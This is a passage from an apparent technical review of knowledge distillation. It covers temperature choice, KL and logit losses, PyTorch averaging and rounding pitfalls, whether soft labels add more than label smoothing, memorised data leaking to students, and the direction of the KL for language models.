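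At T = 10, the teacher's labels in these experiments were almost uniform. The top class's probability was less than 0.01 above the others, and the lowest classes differed by less than 0.0001. To check whether these small differences mattered, Frank and Davis replaced the labels with smoothed hard labels of the same entropy, and in another test shuffled the probabilities of all but the top few classes. Students trained on the original labels did better, so the small differences carried information about which classes resemble each other.

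High temperatures helped only when the teacher had such information to pass on. Frank and Davis found that teachers trained from scratch often worked best at T = 1. The same was true to a lesser degree of teachers pretrained on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, and then trained for a long time on the target task. Low temperatures also worked better on a data set of car models, probably because ImageNet has only generic classes for cars. Frank and Davis built a data set of closely related bird species to test this explanation and saw the same pattern.

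The effect of temperature also depends on the optimiser. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), low temperatures worked better in short runs and high ones in long runs. AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, was much less sensitive to temperature. Frank and Davis's loss has no T² factor, which probably explains part of the difference. Under SGD, a student at T = 40 would take steps about 1/16 the size of those at T = 10, so it would need longer to learn the same amount.

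Lower temperatures work better with other training recipes. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, where students trained on blended images, T = 2 gave the highest accuracy by a small margin, and accuracy fell steadily from T = 4 to T = 10. The differences above T = 4 were under one percentage point, so a coarse search over perhaps 1, 2, 4 and 10 is probably enough for a first run.

Whatever the temperature, the KL does not measure whether the student ranks the classes correctly. For the teacher label (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, fox and dog, a student that outputs (0.7, 0.145, 0.155) wrongly puts dog above fox, yet its loss is 0.020 nats, lower than the 0.027 of the student from the first section, which outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and has the right order. In *Rethinking the Dark Knowledge and Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that this matters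 most when the student is much smaller than the teacher. The student's probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and a student that cannot match all of the teacher's probabilities may end up with a different order. They add a loss that compares the two models' relative confidence in each pair of classes, and report that it trains better students than existing logit-based methods.

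### Choosing a temperature for language models

A language model's labels are far more concentrated than an image classifier's. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 0.0023% of the token probabilities from a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters were above 0.01, which is roughly one token per position with a vocabulary of about 50,000. The paper also shows that different logits can give nearly the same probabilities after the softmax. The KL divergence between the probabilities from the logits (−1, −4, 4) and (1, −9, 6) is about 0.002 nats, although the second token's logit is 8 below the top one in the first case and 15 below it in the second.

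Experimental results differ on whether a high temperature helps. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which covers pretraining (the first, general stage of a language model's training), T = 1 was best for students of every size, and temperatures above 3 made them worse, the smallest ones most of all. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, found large gains from higher temperatures when they distilled models on instructions and answers. With the forward KL, a student with about 0.1 billion parameters improved from 19.7 to 25.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between a generated answer and a reference answer. The best temperatures were mostly between 2.5 and 3.5, and the reverse KL gained much less in this test.

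The two studies judged students differently. The pretraining study measured how well they predicted the next token, for which the teacher's probabilities at T = 1 are the direct target. Luong and Chen judged whole answers, where it may matter more that the student has learned several good continuations. An AI judge also preferred their forward-KL students trained at higher temperatures to those trained at T = 1, in 57.7% of comparisons, a much smaller advantage than the ROUGE-L scores suggest.

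The best temperature can depend on the task, even within one training run. In *Let the Data Decide* (2026), a study of continued pretraining, first-attempt code generation was best with T close to zero, where the soft label is almost a hard label for the teacher's top token. At higher temperatures, a soft label for code may give some probability to tokens that look plausible but break the program. Temperature hardly mattered when the student had 64 or more attempts at each programming problem. Mathematics did best at an intermediate temperature, and a test of commonsense sentence completion improved at higher ones.

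If tasks need different temperatures, single tokens might too. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports that one fixed temperature leaves the entropy of the labels very uneven, with many inputs whose labels stay sharp. Xie, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation*, set a temperature for each token by the distance between the teacher's and the student's probabilities:

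$$T_i = T_{base}\, e^{-c\,s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ runs from −1 for the easiest tokens to 1 for the hardest, and c sets the strength of the effect. Hard tokens get a low temperature, which gives a sharp correction, and easy tokens get a high one, which shows the student more of the teacher's alternatives. Using these temperatures and skipping the easiest tokens raised the average ROUGE-L of a 1.5-billion-parameter student from 31.70 to 32.97 with the reverse KL, but only from 26.56 to 26.63 with the forward KL. The second gain is smaller than the variation between random seeds, and neither result separates the effect of the temperature from that of skipping tokens. On images, Frank and Davis and *Beyond Dark Knowledge* both found no significant benefit from variable temperatures. Given these results, a single well-chosen temperature is the sensible default.

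### KL or squared error on the logits

If high temperatures approach logit matching, one could match the logits directly and not choose a temperature at all. Kim, Oh and colleagues compared the two losses in several settings, measuring the student's test accuracy in percent:

| Setting | Hard labels | KL, T = 1 | KL, T = 20 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, well-trained teacher | 72.68 | 72.90 | 75.15 | 75.54 |
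| CIFAR-100, teacher trained for only 10 epochs | – | 51.36 | 49.69 | 49.20 |
| ImageNet | 76.28 | – | 77.52 | 75.84 |

Squared error on the logits was the best loss with a good teacher on 100 classes. It was the worst with the poorly trained teacher, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it did worse than hard labels alone. Squared error weights every logit equally, including the very negative ones that the teacher's training barely constrained, and ImageNet has many more of these. When Kim, Oh and colleagues gave random labels to more than half of the teacher's training data, the KL loss with a temperature of 1 or below worked best, because the student copied less of what the teacher had wrongly memorised.

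The two losses also treat a constant shift differently. If all of a student's logits are 5 higher than the teacher's, the KL is zero, but the squared error is 25 per class. Kim, Oh and colleagues criticize the KL for ignoring such shifts, since the student's average logit then drifts away from the teacher's. Kim, Shin and colleagues object that the squared error rules out students whose predictions match the teacher's exactly. The second view seems better founded, because a constant shift doesn't change any prediction. However, the squared error beat the infinite-temperature KL by up to 0.45 points in the CIFAR-100 tests.

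Kim, Shin and colleagues instead match the difference between each pair of logits, which stays the same when a constant is added to every logit. With equal weights on all pairs, this loss is the high-temperature limit of the KL up to a constant factor. Its advantage is that you can choose other weights, so that likely tokens count for more. For most runs, the KL with a tuned temperature is the safer starting point. Squared error is worth trying when the teacher is accurate, there are at most hundreds of classes, and the student is large enough to match the teacher closely.

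### Averaging and inputs in code

Some of the most common mistakes in distillation are arithmetic errors in the code. PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, a standard implementation, takes the student's log-probabilities first and the teacher's probabilities second, the reverse of the mathematical notation. If someone passes the student's plain probabilities by mistake, the function still returns a number. For the teacher label (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), it returns a total of −1.29 instead of 0.027. The teacher's labels can also be passed as logarithms, which an older PyTorch page recommends for softmax outputs because it avoids taking the logarithm of a rounded probability.

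The default averaging option, `mean`, divides the total by the number of inputs times the number of classes, K, so the loss comes out too small by a factor of K. With 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a true loss of 1 nat appears as 0.000008. The documentation warns that this is not the true KL and recommends `batchmean`, which divides by the size of the first dimension only. For a language model, the first dimension is usually the number of texts, so the result still grows with the length of the texts. If the data is reshaped so that each position counts as one input, `batchmean` gives the average per token, which can be compared with a per-token threshold.

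### Rounding errors and the copied student

Rounding introduces a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the 32-bit format (FP32) and about 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the 16-bit format (FP16). The KL divergence between two similar distributions is a small difference between larger terms, so the rounding error in those terms can exceed the KL itself. A high temperature makes this worse because it shrinks the KL. At T = 20, a constant student's KL of 0.0015 nats is only about three times the FP16 rounding error, and multiplying by T² afterwards magnifies the error along with the value.

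Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured the error in PyTorch's KL function on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and two compressed 8-bit copies. In FP16, the function understated the average KL by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other, and returned a negative value for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens. Replacing negative values with zero, as is usually advised, leaves the positive errors in place.

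They also tested whether such errors affect training. In each run the student started as an exact copy of its teacher and trained for 300 steps on the forward KL alone. The true loss and gradient are zero at the start, so the student should not move. They ran 2,880 combinations of vocabulary size, number format, optimiser, learning rate, loss function and random seed. The student moved in all 2,160 runs that used PyTorch's own losses and in none of the 720 that used the loss Yang and colleagues wrote.

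The size of the movement depended mostly on the optimiser. SGD takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so the false gradient had little effect, and the student's top choice differed from the teacher's on at most 2.1% of inputs. Adam, like AdamW, rescales its steps, so it turned the false gradient into full-size steps. At the highest learning rate, disagreement reached 31% to 47% in FP32, depending on the vocabulary size, and 97.4% in FP16 with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ in FP32, it stayed below 1%.

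The error arises in the softmax step of the backward pass, where the program rounds q and p separately and then subtracts them. The KL function is not the cause, since replacing only that function left the trained weights identical to the last bit. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, had found the same drift a month earlier in a small network distilled at T = 4. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, the copied student moved away from its teacher and lost accuracy. In FP32 the loss jumped at first and then stayed near 10⁻⁶, and in 64-bit arithmetic the student did not move.

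Both groups avoid the subtraction by starting from the difference between the logits. With $d_k = z_k - v_k$ (after dividing both by T), the gradient is

$$q_k - p_k = p_k\,(e^{s_k} - 1), \qquad s_k = d_k - \log \sum_i p_i e^{d_i}$$

When the logits are equal, every $d_k$ and $s_k$ is zero, so the gradient is exactly zero. The code needs special functions that compute $e^x - 1$ and $\log(1 + x)$ accurately for small $x$. Such code can introduce new faults. In *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Maaz (2026) tested the softmax published by Barron and colleagues with extreme inputs such as the logits (10³⁰⁸, −10³⁰⁸). It failed where PyTorch's own version did not. Barron and colleagues have since corrected their code, which had produced invalid gradients when all but one logit was effectively minus infinity.

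It is uncertain how much this matters in ordinary distillation. Yang and colleagues showed the training effect only for students that start as exact copies, and Barron and colleagues say that such small gaps between student and teacher are uncommon in large-scale training. A small student that starts far from its teacher has true gradients much larger than the rounding error. The risk is greatest when the student begins as a copy or a compressed version of the teacher, as in some forms of self-distillation. In these cases one can run the same test before training by loading the teacher's weights into an uncompressed student, taking a few hundred steps on the matching loss alone with dropout and weight decay turned off, and checking whether the weights have changed.

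## Deciding whether soft labels add anything to hard labels

A student trained on soft labels is often more accurate than the same network trained on hard labels. Part of that gain may not depend on what the teacher has learned, because softening the labels without a teacher also tends to improve accuracy. Finding the source of the gain requires comparing the teacher's labels with simpler targets that leave out part of their content.

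### A ladder of targets

A teacher gives two photographs of cats, A and B, soft labels over the classes cat, fox and dog. A's label is (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) and B's is (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). There are four targets to choose from, and each contains all the information in the one above it.

| Target | Photograph A | Photograph B | Matching loss of a student that outputs it (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard label | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | infinite |
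| smoothed label | (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.036 |
| average teacher label for the class | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.019 |
| teacher's own label | (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) | (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | 0 |

Label smoothing turns a hard label y into (1 − ε)y + ε/K, where K is the number of classes. Here ε is 0.45 to match the teacher's 0.7 for cat, though 0.1 is more usual. The smoothed label is computed from the hard label alone, so both carry only the class. The class-average label also shows that cats in general look more like foxes than like dogs. Only the teacher's own labels show that A looks much more like a fox than B does.

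The 0.019 nats that the class-average label misses are the within-class information in these two labels. For a whole data set it is

$$I_{within} = \sum_c \pi_c H(\bar p_c) - \mathbb{E}_x H(p_x)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of inputs in class c and $\bar p_c$ is the average teacher label for that class. This takes the same single pass of the teacher as the threshold for a constant student, with one running sum of labels per class. By the group formula given earlier, it is also the lowest loss of a student that only tells the classes apart.

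### The evidence from handwritten digits

Hinton and colleagues' MNIST experiments gave the first evidence for the lower rungs of this ladder. Soft labels closed most of the gap between a small network and its teacher (see the first section). The teacher had trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels, and the student had trained only on unshifted ones. Hinton and colleagues concluded that the student had learned some of the teacher's tolerance to shifts from the labels alone.

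The student trained without any 3s made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of 3s. Raising its bias for "3" by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors, 14 of them on 3s. Another student, trained only on 7s and 8s, had a test error rate of 47.3%, which fell to 13.2% after Hinton and colleagues lowered its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6.

Class-average labels could hardly have produced the second result. With only 7s and 8s in the training data, the student would have seen just two targets, and nothing in them would separate a 2 from a 5. It must have used differences among the 7s and among the 8s. Hinton and colleagues chose the bias corrections on the test set, so the corrected figures are somewhat optimistic, but adjusting one number cannot make a network recognise eight new digits.

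These experiments show that soft labels can carry within-class information, but not that this information explains the gain in ordinary training, where the student sees every class.

### The case that soft labels are mostly label smoothing

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, argued that much of the gain comes from regularisation, meaning that soft targets keep the student from becoming overconfident. Their argument starts from the two losses. Up to a constant, training on smoothed labels minimises

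$$(1-\varepsilon)\,H(y, q) + \varepsilon\, D_{KL}(u \,\|\, q)$$

where u is the uniform distribution. Putting the teacher's label p in place of u gives the distillation loss at T = 1. Label smoothing is therefore distillation from a teacher that gives the uniform distribution for every input, as Kim, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets*, also point out. The teacher information of such a teacher is zero.

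Yuan and colleagues then tried teachers that should have had little to teach. Small networks improved larger ones. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet18 trained for one epoch, with an accuracy of 15.48%, raised a MobileNetV2 student from 68.38% to 70.65%, while the fully trained ResNet18 raised it to 71.05%. But 15% is still 15 times better than chance on 100 classes, so the one-epoch teacher's labels may have contained a good deal of information about which classes resemble each other. That makes the result weaker evidence that soft labels help without such information.

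A cleaner test used no trained teacher at all. Yuan and colleagues gave the correct class a probability of 0.99, shared the rest equally among the other classes, and softened the result with a temperature of 20 or more. With 100 classes and T = 20, this target gives the correct class about 1.6% and each other class about 1.0%. The CIFAR-100 accuracies, in percent, were:

| Student | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Hand-made teacher | Trained teacher |
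|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.38 | 69.32 | 70.88 | 71.05 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34 | 70.83 | 72.09 | 72.05 |
| ResNet18 | 75.87 | 77.26 | 77.36 | 77.19 |

The hand-made teacher did about as well as the trained one, although its labels contain no information beyond the class. It also beat ordinary label smoothing, which uses the same information, by more than a point on the two small networks. The way labels are softened evidently matters, so a badly tuned smoothing baseline can make a teacher look useful when it is not. On Tiny-ImageNet, the trained teacher was ahead for all four students, but by at most 0.26 points.

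Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, had already tried to separate the parts of a soft label. Their students had the same architecture as their teachers. In one control, they shuffled the probabilities of all classes except the teacher's top choice, separately for each image, which destroys the class similarities. In another, they trained on hard labels and gave each image a weight equal to the teacher's highest probability for it. The figures are test errors on CIFAR-100, in percent, for four sizes of network:

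| Network | Teacher | Student, own labels | Student, shuffled labels | Student, weighted hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

On average, the teacher's own labels lowered the error by 0.99 points, the shuffled labels by 0.38 and the weighting by 0.11. Roughly 40% of the gain therefore remained without the class similarities. The shuffled labels still contain more information than smoothed labels, because they keep the teacher's confidence on each image.

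Sultan (2023), however, found in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* that the two methods behave differently on four text classification tasks. Label smoothing always makes a model less confident, by design. In most settings, distillation pushed the student's confidence in the opposite direction, and the student took on the confidence of its teacher.

### Teachers trained with label smoothing

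In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found that a teacher trained with label smoothing was more accurate but produced a worse student. On MNIST, a teacher trained on hard labels with dropout had an error of 0.67%, and its student had an error of 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had an error of 0.59%, and its student had an error of 0.91%. This suggests that soft labels do more than smooth, since otherwise the teacher trained on smoothed labels should have distilled at least as well as the other.

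In a repeat of the comparison on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-56 teacher and an AlexNet student, students of teachers trained on hard labels beat students trained directly on smoothed labels. Students of teachers trained on smoothed labels did no better than the directly trained ones, and sometimes worse. The explanation is that smoothing pulls all training images of a class into a tight cluster, equally far from every other class, so the teacher gives them nearly the same label and little within-class information is left.

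Later work disputes how general this is. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that smoothed teachers did not harm students, and that the teacher's accuracy mattered more than how it was trained. The exceptions were data with a few common classes and many rare ones, and data with many classes. Smoothed teachers gave a much higher distillation loss on the training set but similar or better validation accuracy, so one cannot use the training loss to choose between two teachers. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) attributes the disagreement to temperature. It reports that smoothed teachers do harm at high temperatures and recommends a low temperature for them. Checking a particular teacher by computing the within-class information at the training temperature takes little compute.

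### How the gain depends on the amount of data

Most of these comparisons gave the student all of the teacher's training data. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, however, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on the full data set, then trained students of the same architecture on between 2% and 100% of it, with hard labels, smoothed labels or the teacher's soft labels. The table gives the accuracy with hard labels and the percentage-point gain from each of the other two.

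| Share of data | CIFAR-100, hard labels | Smoothing | Distillation | CIFAR-10, hard labels | Smoothing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.44 | +0.48 | +9.77 | 56.92 | −0.66 | +4.74 |
| 10% | 35.36 | +0.38 | +25.46 | 74.20 | −0.84 | +6.01 |
| 20% | 53.21 | +0.48 | +16.72 | 78.82 | −0.22 | +4.80 |
| 40% | 65.66 | +0.60 | +8.75 | 82.35 | −0.16 | +3.26 |
| 100% | 74.42 | +0.47 | +2.12 | 85.43 | +0.28 | +1.53 |

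With a tenth of the data, smoothing adds 0.38 points on CIFAR-100 and distillation adds 25.46, so distillation is not just a better kind of smoothing in that setting. With all of the data, one could still argue that it is. When Lanzillotta and colleagues replaced the teacher's soft labels with hard labels for the teacher's top choice, the gains from distillation shrank, most of all when the student had little data. Students that agreed more often with their teacher on test images also gained more.

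The teacher was trained on all the labelled data, and the student on only 10% of it. The student's 60.8% is a large improvement on 35.4%, but anyone who still has the teacher's data can train on all of it and get 74.4%. The result matters most when the teacher's training data are no longer available or when someone else trained the teacher.

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested that second situation with teachers pretrained on a large image collection, refitting the last layer to each new task. With 1,020 photographs of flowers, students reached 41.4% accuracy with distillation and 35.8% with hard labels. With 75,750 photographs of food, they reached 75.1% with distillation and 81.8% with hard labels. The food teacher was only 70.8% accurate, and with enough data the student did better without it.

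A larger student reaches this point earlier. On a collection of books, a language model four times the size of its teacher did equally well with soft or hard labels once it had about 8% as much text as the teacher. With more text, ordinary training was better. Distillation that saves data does not always save computation, because the teacher has to run on every input. In two of three pairings of language models, distillation used computation less efficiently than ordinary training.

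Neither this experiment nor Yuan's tested class-average labels, so the 25 points could come from class similarities, from within-class information or from both. The closest evidence on this comes from Kim, Ji and colleagues. They compared label smoothing with two kinds of self-distillation, one that pulls together the outputs for different images of the same class, and one that uses the network's own predictions for each image from the previous epoch. The errors on CIFAR-100, in percent, were:

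| Network | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Same output within a class | Own earlier predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.18 | 20.94 | 21.30 | 20.82 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.75 | 19.84 | 20.76 | 19.43 |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.05 | 19.80 | 20.47 | 18.73 |

Pulling a class together did worse than plain smoothing on all three networks, while image-specific targets did better by 0.12 to 1.07 points. This suggests that within-class information helps, but the evidence is weak because the methods also differ in other ways.

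### Soft labels as estimates of class probabilities

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, explain the gain from soft labels without referring to similarities between classes. They assume each input x has a true probability P(y | x) for each class, because some photographs are ambiguous. The recorded hard label is a single random draw from these probabilities. A teacher that knew the true probabilities, which they call a Bayes teacher, would replace the draw with its average, P(y | x).

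Suppose the true probabilities for a photograph are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With a hard label, the student's loss is 0.511, 1.204 or 2.303, depending on which label the annotator recorded. Weighted by the true probabilities, these losses have a mean of 0.829 and a standard deviation of 0.56. With the true probabilities as the soft label, the loss is 0.829 every time. Estimating that mean from hard labels with a standard error of 0.1 would require about 32 independent labels of the same photograph.

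In general, the variance of the loss on a random example splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\ell] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[\ell \mid x]\big)$$

The Bayes teacher removes the randomness in the labels. The student then minimises a more reliable estimate of its true expected loss, and Menon and colleagues prove a tighter bound on how well it generalises. There is no gain when every input has only one possible label, because the labels have no randomness to remove.

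A real teacher's probabilities are wrong to some degree. For a teacher with labels $p_x$ and N training examples, Menon and colleagues bound the squared error in the student's estimate of its expected loss by

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[p_x \cdot \ell\big] + O\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|p_x - P(\cdot \mid x)\|_2\Big)^2$$

The first term shrinks as the student gets more data, but the second does not. Soft labels should therefore help most when data are scarce and may hurt when data are plentiful, as on the food photographs.

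*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) works out the same trade-off exactly for linear regression. With d input variables and n examples, training on real outcomes with noise variance σ² gives an expected error of σ²d/(n − d − 1). Training on a teacher's predictions gives b + τ²d/(n − d − 1), where τ² is the variance of the teacher's random errors and b measures the teacher's systematic error. Take d = 10, σ² = 1, τ² = 0 and b = 0.05. With 111 examples, the expected error is 0.10 for real outcomes and 0.05 for the teacher's predictions. With 1,011 examples, the errors are 0.01 and 0.05. They are equal at 211 examples.

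The account also explains why the most accurate teacher may not be the best one. Menon and colleagues trained ResNet teachers with 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100 and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but their probabilities, measured by cross-entropy and calibration on test images, were best at 14 layers and then got worse. The 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. Cross-entropy on held-out hard labels is therefore a better basis than accuracy for choosing between teachers.

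Less noise in the labels can also speed up training without changing its result. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, prove this for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. With an optimal teacher, the student converges to the same parameters on soft or hard labels, but soft labels make its gradients less noisy. The advantage grows with the variance of the hard labels and is negligible when they are nearly deterministic. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) adds that gradient noise falls as the teacher's probabilities improve.

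Language modelling fits this picture well, since many words can follow most sentences. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation in pretraining helped most on tokens that were hard to predict, whereas label smoothing should help most on easy ones. This is evidence against the smoothing view, but not the definitive refutation the paper claims, because only the benefit of distillation was measured and the benefit of smoothing came from a formula.

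### Where the statistical account stops

Most CIFAR-100 photographs show one recognisable thing, so a Bayes teacher would give them nearly hard labels and remove little randomness. Yet distillation added 25 points with a tenth of the data. The temperatures useful for distillation are also far too high for good probability estimates. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* reports that a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 was well calibrated at a temperature of 1.9, while the best students in Frank and Davis's experiments often trained at 10 or more. The teacher's small probabilities must therefore contain something besides the chance that an annotator would choose another class. Most likely they also reflect how the teacher generalises, as Hinton and colleagues proposed.

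*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) also objects that the account does not explain why minimising the loss on labels from a Bayes teacher, or from a real one, should improve the student's accuracy. *Distilling Double Descent* (2021) argues that a very large teacher may estimate the probabilities badly and still be useful, provided its nearly hard labels preserve which class is most likely. Menon and colleagues say that their bound may be loose and that it gives no necessary condition for a good teacher.

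### Memorised facts that pass through the labels

Random data allow a sharper test, because when labels are random, a student that learns only the class of each training example can do no better than chance on the others. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers to memorise such data, then trained students on the teacher's soft labels for some of the examples and tested them on the rest. In a small experiment with three classes, students trained on hard labels classified about 30% of the held-out examples correctly, which is roughly chance, while students trained on soft labels classified about 50% correctly.

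The simplest example is logistic regression with two classes. The teacher's logit is a weighted sum of d input values. A hard label gives only the sign of that sum, but a soft label gives its exact value, which provides one linear equation in the teacher's d weights. With d independent equations, the student can solve for all the weights. It then matches the teacher on every input, including examples it has never seen.

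The experiments used inputs with d = 1,600 values. If a teacher has memorised 2,000 random examples and the student sees the soft labels of 80% of them, the student has exactly 1,600 equations. Just above that point, the students recovered more than 99% of the held-out labels. The effect also has an upper limit, because a linear teacher can memorise at most about two random examples per input value.

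Behrens and Zdeborová found the same leak in larger models. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, with each sequence randomly assigned one of 1,000 classes. The students were also pretrained GPT-2 models, and the temperature was 20.

| Share of the teacher's examples the student saw | Accuracy on the remaining examples |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
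| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |
| chance | 0.1% |

The paper prints "XX%" where the teacher's accuracy should be, so it is unclear how much the students recovered of what the teacher had memorised.

The leak depends on the temperature. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, and stopped some teachers after they had memorised their examples but before they had learned the rule. At T = 10, students could recover memorised examples held out from their own training, in some cases all of them, but did as badly as the teacher on sums the teacher had never seen. At T = 0.1, where the labels are almost hard, students no longer copied the teacher, and some learned the rule.

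Setting the smallest probabilities to zero lowered the students' accuracy on held-out examples, so Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that the common practice of keeping only the largest few would stop much of the transfer. The number of labels also matters, as the linear case shows. Most of their experiments used the same architecture for teacher and student, and all of them used synthetic data, so it is uncertain how much information leaks in ordinary distillation. But removing sensitive examples from the student's training set does not guarantee that the student learns nothing about them.

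### Controls to run

To learn which part of the label matters in a given project, one can train the same student on each version of the label, with the same inputs, training length and optimiser.

| Comparison | What a gain would show |
|---|---|
| smoothed labels against hard labels | softer targets help, and need no teacher |
| class-average labels against smoothed labels | similarities between classes help |
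| teacher's own labels against class-average labels | within-class information helps |

The smoothed labels should be as soft as the teacher's. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* calculates ε as the average probability that the teacher gives to incorrect classes at the training temperature, multiplied by K/(K − 1). In the cat example this is 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.45, the ε in the first table. Yuan's results suggest also trying a few other values of ε and the hand-made teacher.

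Computing class-average labels takes only one pass of the teacher over the training data and produces a table with one row per class. If the teacher's own labels do no better than this table, the teacher doesn't need to run during training. For a language model, the table would be impractically large, with a row for each of a hundred thousand tokens or more, so shuffling is easier.

A suitable control is the shuffle used by Behrens and Zdeborová, which gives each input the soft label of another input in the same class. The average target is then the class-average label, but each label is still one that the teacher produced. It is best to draw new pairings every epoch so that the student cannot memorise them. Furlanello's shuffle of the lower probabilities within each label also removes the class similarities. *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020)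 tests whether the teacher's confidence matters by exchanging confidences between images in a batch or replacing them with random numbers.

The controls should use as much data as the final student will have, since the same teacher can add 25 points at one dataset size and 2 at another. Each control should be run with several random seeds. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Lanzillotta and colleagues, the gain from smoothing was about 0.5 points and its standard deviation across runs was about as large, so a single pair of runs could easily have shown the opposite.

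## Distilling language models: the direction of the divergence and the choice of text

A language model outputs a whole text, so distilling one requires choosing the direction of the KL divergence and whose text to compute it on. These choices hardly arise for an image classifier, and both affect what can be concluded from a low loss.

### One token at a time

Token-by-token distillation treats every position in a text as a separate classification. Suppose the text is "She flew to New York". The teacher and student both receive "She flew to", and each returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss compares the two distributions. Both models then receive "She flew to New", regardless of what either would have written, and the loss compares their next distributions. Training minimises the average loss over all positions, usually excluding those in the user's question.

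These comparisons add up to a divergence between whole texts. Write P(y) and Q(y) for the teacher's and the student's probability of writing the text y, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ for their next-token distributions after the first t − 1 tokens of y. Then

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P} \sum_t D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t), \qquad D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q} \sum_t D_{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

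The forward KL between whole texts is an average over texts generated by the teacher, and the reverse KL is an average over texts generated by the student. In practice, one can choose the direction of the KL and the source of the text separately.

### A teacher with two peaks

At a single position, the reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability for it:

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

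The reverse KL divergence, KL(student‖teacher), is large when the student gives probability to tokens that the teacher gives almost none. It is much smaller when the student leaves out something the teacher often writes. Both directions of the divergence are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice of direction matters when the student can't do that.

Suppose a teacher names a city in two tokens. It writes "New York" 49.5% of the time, "Los Angeles" 49.5% of the time, and the mixed-up names "New Angeles" and "Los York" 0.5% of the time each. The student's second token cannot depend on its first. The table shows the best such student for each direction of the KL divergence.

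| Student | New York | Los Angeles | Mixed-up names | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spread | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| concentrated | 98% | 0.01% | 2% | 3.87 | 0.68 |

The forward KL is lower for the spread student because it heavily penalises a student that almost never writes "Los Angeles". As a result, half of that student's output is cities that do not exist. The reverse KL is lower for the student that nearly always writes "New York", or equally for one that nearly always writes "Los Angeles". Such a student writes good text but loses half of the teacher's range.

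ICLR Blogposts' *On LLM Knowledge Distillation* illustrates the same behaviour by fitting one bell curve to a teacher with two. When the student also had two bell curves, the forward KL fitted the teacher after about 100 steps and the reverse KL after about 350. In its test on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the direction made almost no difference. The ROUGE-L score was 0.346 with the forward KL and 0.341 with the reverse KL, and fine-tuning without a teacher also scored 0.341.

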